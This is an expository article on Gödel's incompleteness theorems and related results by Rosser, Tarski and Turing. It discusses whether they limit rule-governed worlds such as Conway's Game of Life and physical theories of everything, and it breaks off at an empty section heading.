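# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and universes governed by explicit rules

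## Formal systems, rule-governed worlds and what "complete" can mean

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, the first shows that for any consistent list of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. The theorems are about mathematics, but physicists and philosophers have long asked whether they also limit what a physical theory can do. If a world runs on a short list of explicit rules, does Gödel's theorem imply that some facts about that world can't be derived from the rules?

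In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, a popular account, Wolchover (2026) describes the theorem as showing that no set of axioms "from which everything is supposed to follow" can be complete. Such a set resembles what physicists mean by a theory of everything, a finite set of fundamental laws from which all physical behaviour should follow. Papers disagree about what the theorem implies for such a theory. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no purely algorithmic theory of everything is possible and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. In a short reply, *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) objects that they confuse proving things about a process with carrying it out.

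### A formal system in miniature

A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms in that language, and mechanical rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite sequence of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that an algorithm must be able to check any supposed proof line by line, without regard to what the statements mean.

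Take a language with only two kinds of statement, "*n* is even" and "*n* is not even", where *n* can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. Give it one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule: from "*n* is even", infer "*n* + 2 is even". A proof of "4 is even" then takes three lines.

1. 0 is even. (axiom)
2. 2 is even. (from line 1, by the rule)
3. 4 is even. (from line 2, by the rule)

This system is consistent, since it never proves both a statement and its negation. But it is not deductively complete, which would require it to prove or refute every statement in its language. It cannot prove "3 is even", and it cannot prove "3 is not even" because neither the axiom nor the rule introduces the word "not". So "3 is even" is independent of this system.

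Adding the axiom "1 is not even" and a rule that leads from "*n* is not even" to "*n* + 2 is not even" repairs the toy system, which then settles everything its language can express. "3 is not even", which had no proof before, now has a two-line proof. Provability is always relative to a system, and a statement with no proof in one system has a one-line proof in another that adopts it as an axiom. The systems Gödel studied cannot be completed this way. As long as an algorithm can list the axioms and the system stays consistent, every enlargement leaves further statements independent.

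### The Game of Life

A rule-governed world consists of a set of possible states, a starting state and an explicit rule that gives each next state. The example throughout is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised and Gardner (1970) made widely known in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*. Life is a cellular automaton, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines by a grid of cells, a finite list of states a cell can be in, a neighbourhood for each cell, and a deterministic rule that sets a cell's next state from the present states in its neighbourhood.

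In Life the grid is an infinite plane of squares. Each square is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. The rule has three clauses:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

All births and deaths happen at the same moment, so a newborn cell has no influence until the following generation.

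The simplest pattern that keeps changing is a row of three live cells. If we label cells (column, row) and put the middle one at (0, 0), the live cells are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). Counting each cell's live neighbours gives the next generation.

| Cell | Generation 0 | Live neighbours | Generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | live | 1 | dead |
| (0, 0) | live | 2 | live |
| (1, 0) | live | 1 | dead |
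| (0, 1) | dead | 3 | live |
| (0, −1) | dead | 3 | live |
| the four cells diagonal to (0, 0) | dead | 2 | dead |
| every other cell | dead | 1 or 0 | dead |

The row has become a column. For generation 2, the cells (0, 1) and (0, −1) have one live neighbour each and die, while (0, 0) has two and survives. The dead cells (−1, 0) and (1, 0) now touch all three live cells, so both come alive. This restores the original row, and since the same state always has the same successor, the pattern, which Conway called a blinker, alternates for ever.

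Other small patterns are much less orderly. When Gardner's column went to press, Conway had followed one five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 generations without learning its fate. Longer computer runs later showed that it settles down at generation 1,103.

The Game of Life is a convenient stand-in for physics because its laws are exact and nothing in it is hidden. In 1969 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed that the physical universe is itself a cellular automaton. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak discuss this thesis, using Life as their illustration.

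### Running a rule and proving a statement

A rule-governed world looks rather like a formal system, since both begin with something given and repeatedly apply fixed rules to it. In *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*, Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues (2017) match the starting pattern to the axioms and the update rule to the rules of inference. They also warn that the parallel needs special care, and the places where it fails are important here.

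An update rule determines the next state from the current one. In Life, if *c*(*t*) is the whole grid at generation *t* and Φ applies the rule to every cell at once, then *c*(*t* + 1) = Φ(*c*(*t*)). Each state has exactly one successor, which replaces it. For example, when a row of three live cells becomes a column, the row is gone. An inference rule instead derives a statement from other statements. Several inference rules may apply at the same time, in any order, and earlier theorems stay proved as new ones are added.

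A more basic difference is that a pattern of live cells is not a statement. It cannot be true or false, and it has no negation, so asking whether Life is "consistent" is meaningless until somebody makes statements about it. Even when people use Life as a computer, they have to decide from outside which pattern means "yes" and which means "no". Prokopenko and colleagues use two oscillating patterns for this. Swapping the meanings of the two patterns reverses every answer without changing what happens on the grid.

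A formal system about Life is therefore a second object, separate from Life. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, imagines one. Its axioms would describe the starting pattern and the update rule, and its inference rules would include modus ponens, which leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The blinker's first step then looks like this:

1. At generation 0 the live cells are exactly (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). (axiom for the starting pattern)
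2. If those are exactly the live cells at generation 0, then at generation 1 the live cells are exactly (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). (from the axioms for the update rule, with the neighbour counts left out)
3. At generation 1 the live cells are exactly (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

A machine running Life counts neighbours and changes cells without writing any of this down, and the column appears whether or not anyone has proved that it will. Redden's main point is that a process can move to its next state without first resolving the hard questions about its own behaviour.

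However, repeating the three lines extends the proof along with the run, so one can prove or refute any statement about a named cell at a named generation if the starting pattern is finite. The language of such a system can also express statements about all the steps together, such as Oberhoff's example that, from a given start, square (0, 0) will *never* be occupied. No single step of the run corresponds to that statement.

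### Five meanings of a complete description

In 2008 a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics asked why Gödel's theorem did not alarm the people looking for a theory of everything. In *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, Chow (2008) replied with the example of a computer that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a then-open conjecture about prime numbers, and sets off a world-destroying bomb if it finds one. Chow asked if a theory of physics must predict whether the bomb goes off in order to count as complete. He wrote that invoking Gödel is "simply fuzzy thinking" until somebody specifies the kind of completeness at stake.

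At least five kinds of completeness are in use. In the first, a description is complete if the rules and the starting state together *determine* every event. This is determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains as the laws and the state of the world at one time logically entailing its state at every later time. The Game of Life has this property by construction. The R pentomino's fate was already fixed in 1970, when nobody knew it. Life's present state does not fix its past, though, because an empty grid can follow either from a lone live cell, which dies at once, or from another empty grid. When physicists call a set of laws complete, they often mean something like determinism. Davis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, gives the comparison of Newton's theory of gravity, under which the motion of three bodies is notoriously hard to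 work out, though nobody concludes from this that Newton left out part of the law.

A further requirement is that an algorithm can *generate* the history. This is possible for Life with a finite starting pattern, since a short program can print generation after generation for as long as it runs. But a world can be determined without being computable. For example, an infinite Life grid could contain a row of numbered sites, well apart from one another, with a two-by-two block of live cells at site *n* if the *n*th computer program eventually stops, and no live cells anywhere else. Every cell in a block has three live neighbours and survives, so nothing ever changes, and the rule and the starting state fix the whole future. Yet no algorithm can print even generation 0, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program stops. Shipman (2008), in *Completeness formulations*, raises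 the same possibility for real physics, where a theory might exactly define a measurable constant whose digits no procedure could compute. Measuring such a constant could reveal mathematical facts that the standard axioms cannot prove.

Deductive completeness is different because it requires the axioms to *settle every statement* about the world. Some statements about all of time are easy to prove. For the blinker, "cell (2, 0) is never live" has a short proof, because the pattern repeats every two generations and the cell is dead in both. Many patterns never repeat, so this method does not work for them. If a pattern eventually dies out, running it long enough will show this, and the record of the run is a proof. If it never dies out, the run shows only that it has not died out yet. Someone may find an argument that covers all generations at once, but nothing guarantees that a given formal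 system contains one. Patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so Gödel's theorem applies to them. Any consistent, effectively axiomatized system able to describe such patterns leaves some statement of the form "this pattern never dies out" independent.

One can also require that the axioms fit only one structure, a property logicians call categoricity. Suppose a pattern never dies out, but a certain consistent system for Life cannot prove this. Adding the false axiom "this pattern eventually dies out" leaves the system consistent. For each number n, the enlarged system proves that the pattern is alive at generation n, yet it also proves that the pattern is dead at some generation it never identifies. Oberhoff compares this with a government that denies a reactor fire, which is lying but does not contradict itself as long as its story stays the same. In ordinary first-order logic,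 any consistent set of axioms describes at least one structure. The enlarged system therefore describes one too, a deviant version of Life with extra generations that cannot be reached by counting from zero. The original axioms fit both this version and the real one, so they are not categorical. A stronger logic, which can quantify over all possible sets of generations, does rule out the deviant versions, but then no mechanical rules of inference capture everything that follows from the axioms.

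The last kind of completeness concerns what an inhabitant can know. McCarthy (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, points out that since Life patterns can compute and reproduce themselves, a Life world could contain physicists. They might discover, or at least conjecture, that their fundamental physics is a particular cellular automaton, and they would then have all of that physics. Their mathematics could be the same as ours and would never be finished. They would also be ignorant of some things for reasons unrelated to Gödel. No influence in Life travels faster than one cell per generation, so they could not learn of an event a thousand cells away for at least a thousand generations. A lone cell that died in the past has left no trace. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on determinism notes, in any world remotely like ours, an intelligence that is part of the world cannot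 have enough computing power to predict that world's actual future.

Gödel's theorem is directly about deductive completeness, and the dispute is over what it implies for the other four senses of "complete". The logician Solomon Feferman, in a 2004 letter to The New York Review of Books, granted that an axiomatic physics containing arithmetic would leave some arithmetical propositions undecided, but held that this "tells us nothing about the specifically physical laws", which could still be complete. Faizal and colleagues draw conclusions about the physical world much more directly from the limits of proof. In their account, spacetime has to emerge as a theorem of the fundamental theory, and the true statements that the theory cannot prove correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole.

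Life gives a reason to doubt that correspondence. The state of a particular object at a particular time corresponds to the state of a particular cell at a particular generation, and a formal system for Life can always settle statements of that kind when the starting pattern is finite. It may not settle every statement about an entire endless history. Redden argues that to conclude from this incompleteness that no algorithm can run a world, one would need evidence of a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable problem, meaning an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case.

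## What Gödel, Tarski and Turing proved in the 1930s, and when it applies

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to every formal system that meets three conditions, and only to those systems. Applying it to a rule-governed world or a theory of physics therefore requires checking the conditions first.

### The first theorem and its conditions

In its modern form the theorem concerns any formal system F that

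- is effectively axiomatized,
- is consistent, and
- contains Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers.

For every such F, some statement in the language of F is independent of F.

A formal system F is effectively axiomatized if an algorithm can list its axioms. Smith (2011), in *Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, warns against confusing the ability to check a proof with the ability to tell whether a statement has one. A program can print every proof in F one after another, so it will eventually print a proof of any provable statement. If the statement has no proof, the program keeps printing forever.

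Robinson arithmetic, or Q, takes its name from the American mathematician Raphael Robinson. It has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", and symbols for addition and multiplication, so that SS0 stands for 2. The axioms hold for all numbers *x* and *y*:

- S*x* is never 0.
- If S*x* = S*y*, then *x* = *y*.
- Every number except 0 is the successor of some number.
- *x* + 0 = *x*
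- *x* + S*y* = S(*x* + *y*)
- *x* × 0 = 0
- *x* × S*y* = (*x* × *y*) + *x*

These axioms are enough to compute any particular sum or product. For 2 + 2, the fifth axiom turns SS0 + SS0 into S(SS0 + S0) and then into SS(SS0 + 0), and the fourth turns that into SSSS0, which is 4. Q lacks induction, the principle that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. Adding induction gives Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers.

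A system can contain Q without having any symbols for numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough to define substitutes for numbers, addition and multiplication inside the system and prove the translated axioms of Q there. Set theory qualifies because certain sets can serve as numbers. A physical theory of particles or fields may contain arithmetic in the same indirect way.

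Gödel's original proof, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), assumed ω-consistency (omega-consistency), a stronger condition than consistency. A system fails this condition if it proves that some number has a certain property but also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number does not have it. The Life system with the false axiom "this pattern eventually dies out" was consistent but not ω-consistent. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough for incompleteness.

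### How the proof works

Gödel began by replacing formulas with numbers. Each basic sign gets an odd number, such as 1 for "0", 3 for "S" and 5 for "not", with larger numbers for variables. A string of signs gets the number 2 raised to the number of its first sign, times 3 raised to the number of its second, times 5 raised to the number of its third, and so on through the primes. The string "S0" becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Since 24 breaks into primes in only one way, anyone can work back from 24 to "S0". A proof is a sequence of formulas and gets a number by the same method. The numbers for formulas and proofs are enormous, but nobody has to write them out. The formula "0 = 0", which takes sixteen signs in Gödel's official notation, has a number more than a thousand digits long.

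The next step is to express provability in arithmetic. Once formulas and proofs have numbers, "*m* is the number of a proof in F of formula number *n*" is a relation between two numbers that an algorithm can check. Q can represent every such relation, so there is a formula Prf(*x*, *y*) such that F proves Prf(*m*, *n*) whenever the relation holds between *m* and *n*, and refutes Prf(*m*, *n*) whenever it does not. Let Prov(*y*) abbreviate "there is an *x* such that Prf(*x*, *y*)", and write ⌜A⌝ for the number of a formula A. If F proves A, then F proves Prov(⌜A⌝), because the proof of A has some number *m* and F proves Prf(*m*, ⌜A⌝). But if A has no proof in F, F may be unable to prove "not Prov(⌜A⌝)", because that statement rules out infinitely many candidate proofs at once.

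The step that surprises most people is the diagonal lemma. For any formula B(*x*) about a number *x*, there is a sentence D such that F proves

D if and only if B(⌜D⌝).

*Back to Basics* (Smith 2009) gives a short proof. The diagonalization of a formula with one free variable is the result of putting the formula's own number in place of that variable. An algorithm can compute the diagonalization's number from the original formula's number, so F has a formula Diag(*x*, *y*) that represents this operation. Let E(*x*) be the formula "for every *y*, if Diag(*x*, *y*) then B(*y*)", and let D be its diagonalization, E(⌜E⌝), which is "for every *y*, if Diag(⌜E⌝, *y*) then B(*y*)". Since D is the diagonalization of E, the number of D is the only *y* that satisfies Diag(⌜E⌝, *y*). F proves this too, so F proves that D is equivalent to B(⌜D⌝).

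Gödel's sentence G comes from applying the lemma to the formula "not Prov(*x*)". F then proves

G if and only if not Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose F proves G. Then F also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), because whenever F proves a sentence, it proves that the sentence is provable. But F also proves "not Prov(⌜G⌝)", because that is equivalent to G. So F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

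Suppose instead that F refutes G. Then F proves Prov(⌜G⌝), the statement that some number is the number of a proof of G. If F is consistent, no such proof exists, so F also proves, for each number separately, that it is not the number of a proof of G. ω-consistency forbids this combination, so if F is ω-consistent, it does not refute G.

Rosser removed the need for ω-consistency by changing the provability formula. His version counts a formula as provable if it has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller number. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that F proves equivalent to "R is not provable in Rosser's sense". If F is consistent and proves R, with proof number *n*, then no number below *n* belongs to a proof of "not R", and F can verify this because there are only finitely many cases. F therefore proves that R is provable in Rosser's sense, and so refutes R, which contradicts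 its consistency. If F is consistent and refutes R, with proof number *k*, then F can similarly verify that no number up to *k* belongs to a proof of R. Any proof of R would then have a larger number than the proof of "not R", so F proves that R is not provable in Rosser's sense. F then proves R, which again contradicts its consistency. A consistent F therefore neither proves nor refutes R.

People often describe G as "true but unprovable". With the natural choice of formulas this is right, as long as "unprovable" means unprovable in F. G is then equivalent to the statement that no number is the number of a proof of G in F, which is true if F is consistent. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later built an argument about human minds on this point. The popular gloss that G asserts its own unprovability needs care, because the diagonal lemma provides only an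 equivalence that F proves, and a system with false axioms can prove false equivalences. Smith takes such a system, attaches one of its false theorems to the formula Diag, and obtains a false sentence that is independent of the system and meets the formal definition of a Gödel sentence.

### Consistency and truth

The argument that F does not prove G assumed only that F is consistent. Let Con(F) be the sentence "not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)", which is true exactly when F is consistent. If F contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q (Peano arithmetic is more than enough), we can carry out the argument inside F. This requires three facts about provability: if A is a theorem of F, then F proves that A is provable; F proves that if A and "if A then B" are provable, then so is B; and F proves that if A is provable, then so is Prov(⌜A⌝). The derivation goes as follows.

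1. F proves "if G, then not Prov(⌜G⌝)". So F proves that if G is provable, "not Prov(⌜G⌝)" is provable.
2. F also proves that if G is provable, Prov(⌜G⌝) is provable.
3. So F proves that if G is provable, a contradiction is provable. Turned round, this becomes "if Con(F), then not Prov(⌜G⌝)", and the last part is equivalent to G.

If F proved Con(F), it would therefore prove G, which no consistent F can do. So a consistent, effectively axiomatized system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem. Gödel only sketched the proof, and the first detailed one appeared in a 1939 book by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. The theorem depends on how consistency is expressed. If Con(F) uses Rosser's notion of provability instead of the ordinary one, F can prove it, but only because Rosser's definition excludes any proof of a statement when F has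 an earlier proof of its negation.

A related theorem, usually credited to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, is that a consistent F with enough arithmetic has no formula True(*x*) for which it proves "True(⌜A⌝) if and only if A" for every sentence A. If it had one, the diagonal lemma, applied to "not True(*x*)", would give a sentence L that F proves equivalent to "not True(⌜L⌝)". F would then prove that L is both true and not true, which is impossible because F is consistent. By a similar argument, no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the numbers of the true arithmetical sentences.

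According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gödel first reached incompleteness in 1930 through the undefinability of truth. Arithmetic can define provability in F but cannot define arithmetical truth, so the two cannot coincide. If F is sound, some true statements must therefore be unprovable in it. This proof is shorter than the one Gödel published, but it does not produce a particular unprovable statement. It also relies on a notion of truth, which many philosophers in Vienna regarded with suspicion and which the published proof avoids.

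### The halting problem

Gödel's theorem relies on effective axiomatization, which requires an exact notion of algorithm. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied one by describing an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. His machines were meant to run for ever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem, which textbooks commonly credit the paper with proving undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper. Stephen Kleene published the now familiar argument that the halting problem is undecidable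 in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

If some program H could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input, we could write a program *q* that takes the text of any program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* halts when its input is its own text. *q* would loop forever if H output yes and stop if H output no. When *q* ran on its own text, it would therefore halt if H output that it doesn't, and loop forever if H output that it does. H would be wrong in either case, so no such program exists.

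Incompleteness follows quickly if we assume that F is sound, meaning that it proves nothing false. Suppose that F is also effectively axiomatized and proves every true statement of the form "program *e* never halts". We could then test whether a program *e* halts by running it one step at a time and printing the next theorem of F after each step. If *e* halts, the run will show it. If *e* never halts, the theorem "program *e* never halts" will eventually be printed. The test would always finish with the right answer, which is impossible because no program can decide halting for every program. So some program never halts, but F does not prove that it never halts. F does not prove that it halts either, since that would be false.

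One such program searches through the proofs of F for a proof of 0 = 1 and halts if it finds one. The statement "This program never halts" expresses the consistency of F, which F cannot prove if the second theorem applies to it. In a 2004 discussion among logicians, *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, one contributor liked the halting proof because it avoids Gödel's self-referential sentence. Enderton (2004) thought "disguises" was the better word. If we work through the proof for a particular system to find its unprovable statement, we get a sentence of Gödel's kind.

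"Undecidable" applies here only to the whole family of questions about programs. For any single program, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. A single statement can, however, be independent of a system F, meaning that F can neither prove nor refute it. The halting proof connects undecidability to independence. If F is sound and effectively axiomatized, the undecidability of the family guarantees that at least one statement in the family is independent of F.

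### Why "eventually" is easier to prove than "never"

The halting test above could establish that *e* halts by running the program, but it needed F to establish that *e* never halts. The same difference shows up inside formal arithmetic.

An existential (Σ1) statement has the form "there is a number *n* such that ...", where a finite calculation can check the rest for each *n*. "This program halts" and "this pattern eventually dies out" have this form, with *n* as the number of steps. A universal (Π1) statement has the form "for every number *n*, ...", where the rest can be checked in the same way.

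Q proves every true existential statement. Some particular number *n* makes such a statement true. Checking that *n* works is a finite calculation, and Q can reproduce any such calculation line by line, much as it reproduced 2 + 2 = 4. Q can then deduce that some number works. So if a program eventually halts, Q proves that it halts.

Q does not prove every true universal statement, however. Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, gives the example "no number is its own successor". Q can prove this for each particular number (0 ≠ S0, S0 ≠ SS0, and so on), but it cannot prove the general statement. To show why, Heck adds one object, A, to the ordinary numbers and stipulates that A is its own successor. Any sum that includes A equals A, and so does any product that includes A, except that multiplying by 0 gives 0. All the axioms of Q hold in this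 structure, but "no number is its own successor" is false there because of A, so the statement cannot follow from the axioms.

Peano arithmetic, which adds induction to Q, proves this statement easily. But any consistent, effectively axiomatized system that contains Q still leaves some true universal statement unproved, such as its Gödel sentence.

Smith points out that if a universal statement is independent of a consistent system containing Q, then the statement is true. If it were false, some number would be a counterexample, and its negation would be a true existential statement, which Q would prove. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a universal statement, so a proof that it is independent of Peano arithmetic would also prove it true. For the same reason, a Life pattern survives for ever if such a system can neither prove nor disprove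 that it does.

### Theories that escape

Several important theories are deductively complete. Each of them fails one of the theorem's conditions.

| Theory | What it describes | Why the theorem does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Presburger arithmetic | whole numbers with addition only | too little arithmetic |
| Theory of the real field | real numbers with addition and multiplication | too little arithmetic |
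| Theory of a finite structure | finitely many objects | too little arithmetic |
| True arithmetic | whole numbers with addition and multiplication | no algorithm can list the axioms |
| Second-order arithmetic, in its full sense | whole numbers and all sets of them | no mechanical rules yield all the consequences |

Presburger arithmetic can state and prove that every number is either even or odd, because "even" means *y* + *y* for some *y*. It cannot define multiplication in general, and without multiplication it cannot represent the relation between a proof and the formula it proves. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that Presburger arithmetic is complete. Thoralf Skolem showed a year later that the theory of multiplication without addition is also complete, so arithmetic becomes incomplete only when it includes both operations.

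Tarski proved that the theory of the real field is complete and that an algorithm can settle every statement in its language, even though the theory has both addition and multiplication. The algorithm removes phrases such as "there is an *x*" and "for every *x*" one at a time. For instance, "there is a real number *x* such that *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" is equivalent to *b*² − 4*c* ≥ 0, which no longer mentions *x*. Repeating this turns any complete statement into a comparison of particular numbers, which a calculation settles.

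This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem because the language of the real field can't define the set of whole numbers. It can name each whole number, as 1, 1 + 1 and so on, but no formula built from addition, multiplication and order is true of all the whole numbers and nothing else. An equation can have real solutions without having whole-number ones. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 3 has infinitely many real solutions but no whole-number solutions. Tarski's algorithm determines whether a given polynomial equation has a real solution, but no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich proved this in 1970, completing the work of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. So for every sound, effectively axiomatized system, some equation has no whole-number solutions but the system can't prove that it has none.

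In a finite structure, one can check "for every *x*" by going through all the objects. Heck's smallest example has the single axiom "any two things are identical", which settles every statement in a language that has only identity and the ordinary words of logic. A Life grid of 100 cells whose edges join up can be checked in a similar way. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so its history must start repeating within that many generations, and a long enough run settles whether a pattern ever dies out. The axioms of Q cannot hold in any finite structure, because they make 0, S0, SS0 and so on all different.

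True arithmetic is the set of all true statements about whole numbers, taken together as axioms. It is consistent, contains Q, and by definition settles every statement about whole numbers. But no algorithm can list its axioms, since such a list could be used to decide whether any given program halts. Its completeness therefore gives us no general method for finding out which statements are true.

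The axioms of second-order arithmetic fit only one structure, because their principle of induction covers every set of numbers, including sets that no formula defines. An arithmetical statement is therefore true exactly when it is a consequence of the axioms, meaning that it is true in every structure that fits them. No mechanical rules can generate all these consequences, because an algorithm could then list the truths of arithmetic, which is impossible. If logicians choose some mechanical rules for reasoning about sets of numbers, the result is an ordinary formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to it.

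In a deductively complete, effectively axiomatized system, an algorithm can always tell whether a statement is a theorem by listing theorems until the statement or its negation appears. Some incomplete systems also have an algorithm that can tell which statements are theorems. In the first toy system for even numbers, "3 is even" was independent, yet anyone could tell at a glance which statements had proofs. *Gödel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (Salehi, 2012) shows that if an algorithm can tell which statements are theorems of a consistent system, then the system has a complete and consistent extension with the same property. Systems like Q have no such extension. Q does have complete and consistent extensions, including true arithmetic, but no algorithm can list the axioms of any of them.

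### Does physics inherit incompleteness from mathematics?

*The Relativity of Existence* (2012) makes a common inference: current theories of physics "are very mathematical, and hence both of Gödel's theorems apply." The inference is invalid as stated, because Euclidean geometry is also very mathematical, and Tarski proved it complete, essentially by translating points into coordinates and statements about figures into real algebra. A fair amount of physics can be expressed in real algebra too. In special relativity, whether a flash of light at one event can reach another depends on whether the square of the distance between them equals the square of the time elapsed (with the speed of light set to 1), a polynomial equation in real numbers. *A logical treatment of special relativity, with and without faster-than-light observers* (2013) gives decidability as a possible advantage of writing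 a physical theory in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "every" and "some" applied to individual objects. If the theory turns out to be decidable, a computer can determine which statements belong to it.

But a small addition to real algebra is enough to bring back incompleteness. If we add a predicate that is true of exactly the whole numbers, we can express all of arithmetic, and no effective list of axioms settles every statement in the new language. Adding the sine function has the same effect because we can use it to define the whole numbers. Sine is zero at 0, π, 2π and so on. We can define π as the smallest positive number at which sine is zero, and then *x* is a whole number, positive or negative, exactly when sin(π*x*) = 0. An ideal pendulum that swings for ever, or a wave that extends without limit, supplies such a function. Its passages through the midpoint can stand for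 the whole numbers, so every statement of arithmetic can be rewritten as a statement about those passages.

Sine can define the whole numbers only over an unlimited range. Over a finite stretch, it has only finitely many zeros and cannot define them. Mathematicians call a structure on the real numbers o-minimal if every set of real numbers that a formula defines consists of finitely many points and intervals. An o-minimal structure therefore cannot define the whole numbers. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) applies such structures to physics. It notes that the real exponential function, which only grows, gives an o-minimal structure, while the complex exponential function is excluded because it oscillates infinitely often.

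O-minimality does not guarantee that an algorithm can settle every statement about a structure. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* describes real algebra as the only o-minimal structure whose theory is known to be decidable. Tarski conjectured that the theory stays decidable when one adds the real exponential function, which physicists use to describe radioactive decay. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved this assuming Schanuel's conjecture, a broad, unproven statement about which algebraic relations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. Under the same assumption, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a simple set of axioms that settles every statement about the real numbers with the exponential.

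A simpler way to lose decidability is to add to real algebra a name for a constant of the kind Shipman imagined, whose digits no algorithm can compute. The structure remains o-minimal, because naming one point does not make any infinite set of scattered points definable. But no effective list of axioms can settle every statement about the structure, because an algorithm could then compute the constant's digits by using the axioms to settle comparisons such as "the constant is less than 3/7".

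Incompleteness can therefore enter a physical theory through counting, endless oscillation or an uncomputable constant, and whether it does depends on the theory. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019) discusses the objection that the mathematics of known physics is too simple for Gödel's theorem. It replies that this misses the main point, because incompleteness comes from self-reference, and physics has plenty of that since observers are part of the universe they describe. This reply overlooks that self-reference in Gödel's proof requires a language that can express provability. A person can number the formulas of Presburger arithmetic just as Gödel numbered those of *Principia*, but the language has no formula that expresses "provable" for those numbers. Observers would bring in Gödel's theorem only if the theory could also express enough arithmetic to describe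 what they write down.

A better argument for applying the theorem to physics is that most working theories allow for whole numbers. Physicists count particles, consider oscillations with no last cycle and ask what happens after arbitrarily many steps. Restricting a theory to real algebra makes it complete, but only by removing such questions from its language. If the language includes them, any consistent, effectively axiomatized version of the theory leaves some statements independent. The theorem guarantees independent statements only about the numbers the theory can define. One such statement is that an ideal pendulum connected to a certain computer never triggers an alarm. It doesn't follow that the theory lacks a law, or that there is an experiment of limited duration whose outcome it fails to predict.

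### A stronger system may settle the statement

Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, but the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, prove both its consistency and the corresponding Gödel sentence. Gödel noted in 1931 that his independent statements become provable once one adds variables for a further level of sets. The stronger system has its own Gödel sentence, which a still stronger system can prove. Every statement of arithmetic is provable or refutable in some system, but there may be no good reason to accept that system's axioms.

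Goodstein's theorem is an example that does not involve formulas about provability. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step rewrites the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and its number of steps has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

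In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this for all starting numbers at once, although it can prove each separate case. For example, even Q proves that the sequence starting from 4 reaches 0, because that is a true existential statement, but a proof that simply followed the sequence would be too long for anyone to write down. Goodstein proved the general statement using infinite ordinal numbers, which extend the whole numbers beyond the finite. Gerhard Gentzen had used closely related reasoning in 1936 to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

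The independence of the continuum hypothesis, which concerns how many real numbers there are, is more troublesome. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this result doesn't indicate whether the hypothesis is true, false or perhaps neither. The statement that a certain Life pattern never dies out is much simpler, because it is about one pattern and the ordinary sequence of generations. It is therefore either true or false, whatever a given set of axioms can prove.

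## Cellular automata and what can be proved about a world with known rules

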